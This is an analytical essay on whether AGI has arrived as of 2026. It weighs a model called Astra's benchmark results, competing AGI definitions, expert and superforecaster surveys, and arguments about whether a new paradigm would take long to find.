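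NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes LeCun's reply to Musk's claim that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun objected that there were still no cars that could drive themselves anywhere, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. Other users replied that driverless taxis already carry paying passengers. LeCun's objection is some evidence that AI has not met Chollet's definition, which covers every human skill, but it does not bear on FRI's, which leaves out physical occupations.

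### Office work

Astra did worse on tests of computer use and professional tasks, which are closer to ordinary jobs, than it did in mathematics. On OSWorld 2.0, in which a model operates a computer, it scored 72.6%, at about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) reports that Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of complex professional assignments, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which resembles real office processes. The article concludes that Astra can match or beat people when the rules are clear and the answers can be checked, but still often fails when the process is long and the goal is vague.

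IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 5.2 percentage points higher than the first Astra on Agents' Last Exam, at less than a third of the cost. Its score would be about 64.5% if both figures were calculated the same way. It also scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor on GDPval v2, OpenAI's internal test of longer projects in consulting, finance and design.

None of these scores directly shows whether the system outperforms people, which is the charter's standard. A model that gets 64.5% would be better than a professional who gets 50% but worse than one who gets 90%. The original GDPval compares models' work with that of experienced professionals, but EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) says OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra. An improvement over the previous model on GDPval v2 doesn't show how Astra compares with professionals.

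Physical work makes the charter's standard harder to meet. Suppose physical work accounts for 40% of the value of all work, and Astra can do none of it. To outperform people at more than half of all work, Astra would have to beat them at more than five-sixths of the rest. That is unlikely, given its failures on office tasks and the fact that some users found GPT-6.2 Astra misread their requests or stopped too early. FRI's standard leaves out physical work but is stricter about everything else, because a model has to beat nine professionals in ten in almost every field and can't make up for a mediocre result in one with an excellent result in another.

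Earlier in 2026, Brockman said he was "70 to 80% there" on whether AGI had arrived, and he expected systems within a couple of years that could do almost any intellectual task on a computer, though still unevenly. After Astra's launch he said that for him personally, "I do think we're there." That is a defensible use of the term AGI, but it doesn't show that Astra meets the standard in his company's charter.

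### What experts expect

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey as part of its presidential panel's report on the future of AI research. Of 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them in academia, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

Sceptics can fairly cite this survey as evidence that doubt about scaling extends beyond a few well-known critics. But the phrase "current AI approaches" left it unclear whether reinforcement learning on written reasoning was included, which had been public for only months. The respondents also weren't a random sample of researchers. The question was whether scaling current approaches would be enough, so someone who expected AGI within ten years, but only after one further discovery, could have answered "very unlikely".

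*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports FRI's April and May survey of its expert panel and of superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. FRI asked them whether and when most panelists would agree that AGI exists, under the demanding definition above. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it does happen, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Multiplying the experts' 80% by one half gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, though medians from a group can't strictly be combined in this way.

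These forecasts came before Astra and the Riemann proof. FRI itself has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. For example, according to Yudkowsky, forecasters still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis around 2035 a week before Alpöge's announcement. The 2050 date may not be wrong by as much, since FRI's definition depends on the occupations where AI improves most slowly, but these underestimates make it a poor reason to be confident that AGI is decades away.

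### Altman's missing architecture

In a talk in March 2026, Altman said he would bet there was "another new architecture to find" that would be as large an improvement as transformers had been over LSTMs, the networks many language systems used previously. He suggested using AI to help find it. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus treats this as an admission that scaling won't lead to AGI. He contrasts it with Altman's claim fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI as people usually understand it.

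In the passage Marcus quotes, Altman predicted that a better architecture exists, but he didn't say that AGI requires it. He could still have thought that the present architecture would reach AGI more slowly or at greater cost. Marcus is more convincing when he says that Altman's emphasis had changed, and that someone who was sure of the existing approach would have less reason to look for a "mega breakthrough".

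A new architecture also doesn't have to replace next-token prediction. Developers trained LSTMs, an earlier architecture, to predict text too, and OpenAI trained one on Amazon reviews in 2017. The transformer changed how a network relates the parts of a text to each other but kept the same training objective. If the next architecture does the same, Marcus could be right that today's design is insufficient without refuting Sutskever's earlier argument about prediction.

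### Would a new paradigm take long?

Many sceptics infer that if AGI needs a new paradigm, it must be far away. The blogger Scott Alexander disputes this in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. If t years have passed since the last big advance, the chance that the next one comes within another s years is

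s / (t + s)

Alexander gives only the results, but this formula reproduces them. He dates the transformer to nine years ago, so the chance of an equally large advance is 50% within nine years and 25% within three. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, so the chance of an advance that large is 25% within about five years. People who think language models are enough to reach AGI expect it in roughly the same time.

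The same formula also gives a 25% chance that the next advance as big as the transformer will take more than 27 years, and a 25% chance that the next one as big as deep learning will take more than 48. Alexander's own list of landmarks includes a similarly long wait, the 43 years between the multi-layer perceptron (an early neural network) in 1967 and modern deep learning. So the rule is a good argument against being sure that AGI is distant, but it doesn't justify being sure that AGI is close either.

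One objection to the rule is that the easiest discoveries may already be gone. Alexander replies that the number of researchers has grown very fast and that AI may soon add to it, so he treats the rule as an upper bound on the wait. Another objection is that a new idea might take years to become useful, just as five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. He replies that most of that time went into scaling up, and that companies now have enough computing power to scale a new idea quickly.

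The second reply works better for some ideas than for others. A new architecture that learns from text could use existing data centres immediately. But the kind of agent Sutton wants has to learn from the consequences of its actions, and more chips can't make a factory or a hospital run faster. His partner Javed also doubts that simulations can replace the real world.

Another problem is that the rule estimates when some large advance will come, which may not be the advance AGI needs. Alexander lists chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and chain of thought in 2024 as landmarks, but neither satisfied LeCun or Marcus. If AGI needs two or three more discoveries, each building on the last, three years would rarely be enough.

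He also argues that companies won't adopt a new paradigm while scaling still works, and that if it stops working, they will try the proposals they already have and lose only a few months. OpenAI's use of reinforcement learning is a partial precedent. Progress on Epoch AI's index continued after newspapers reported a pretraining plateau in November 2024. But OpenAI had already released o1-preview by then, and reinforcement learning built on existing language models. A company that had to replace the language model itself would need an alternative that works equally well at scale, and none of the rivals' published results comes close yet.
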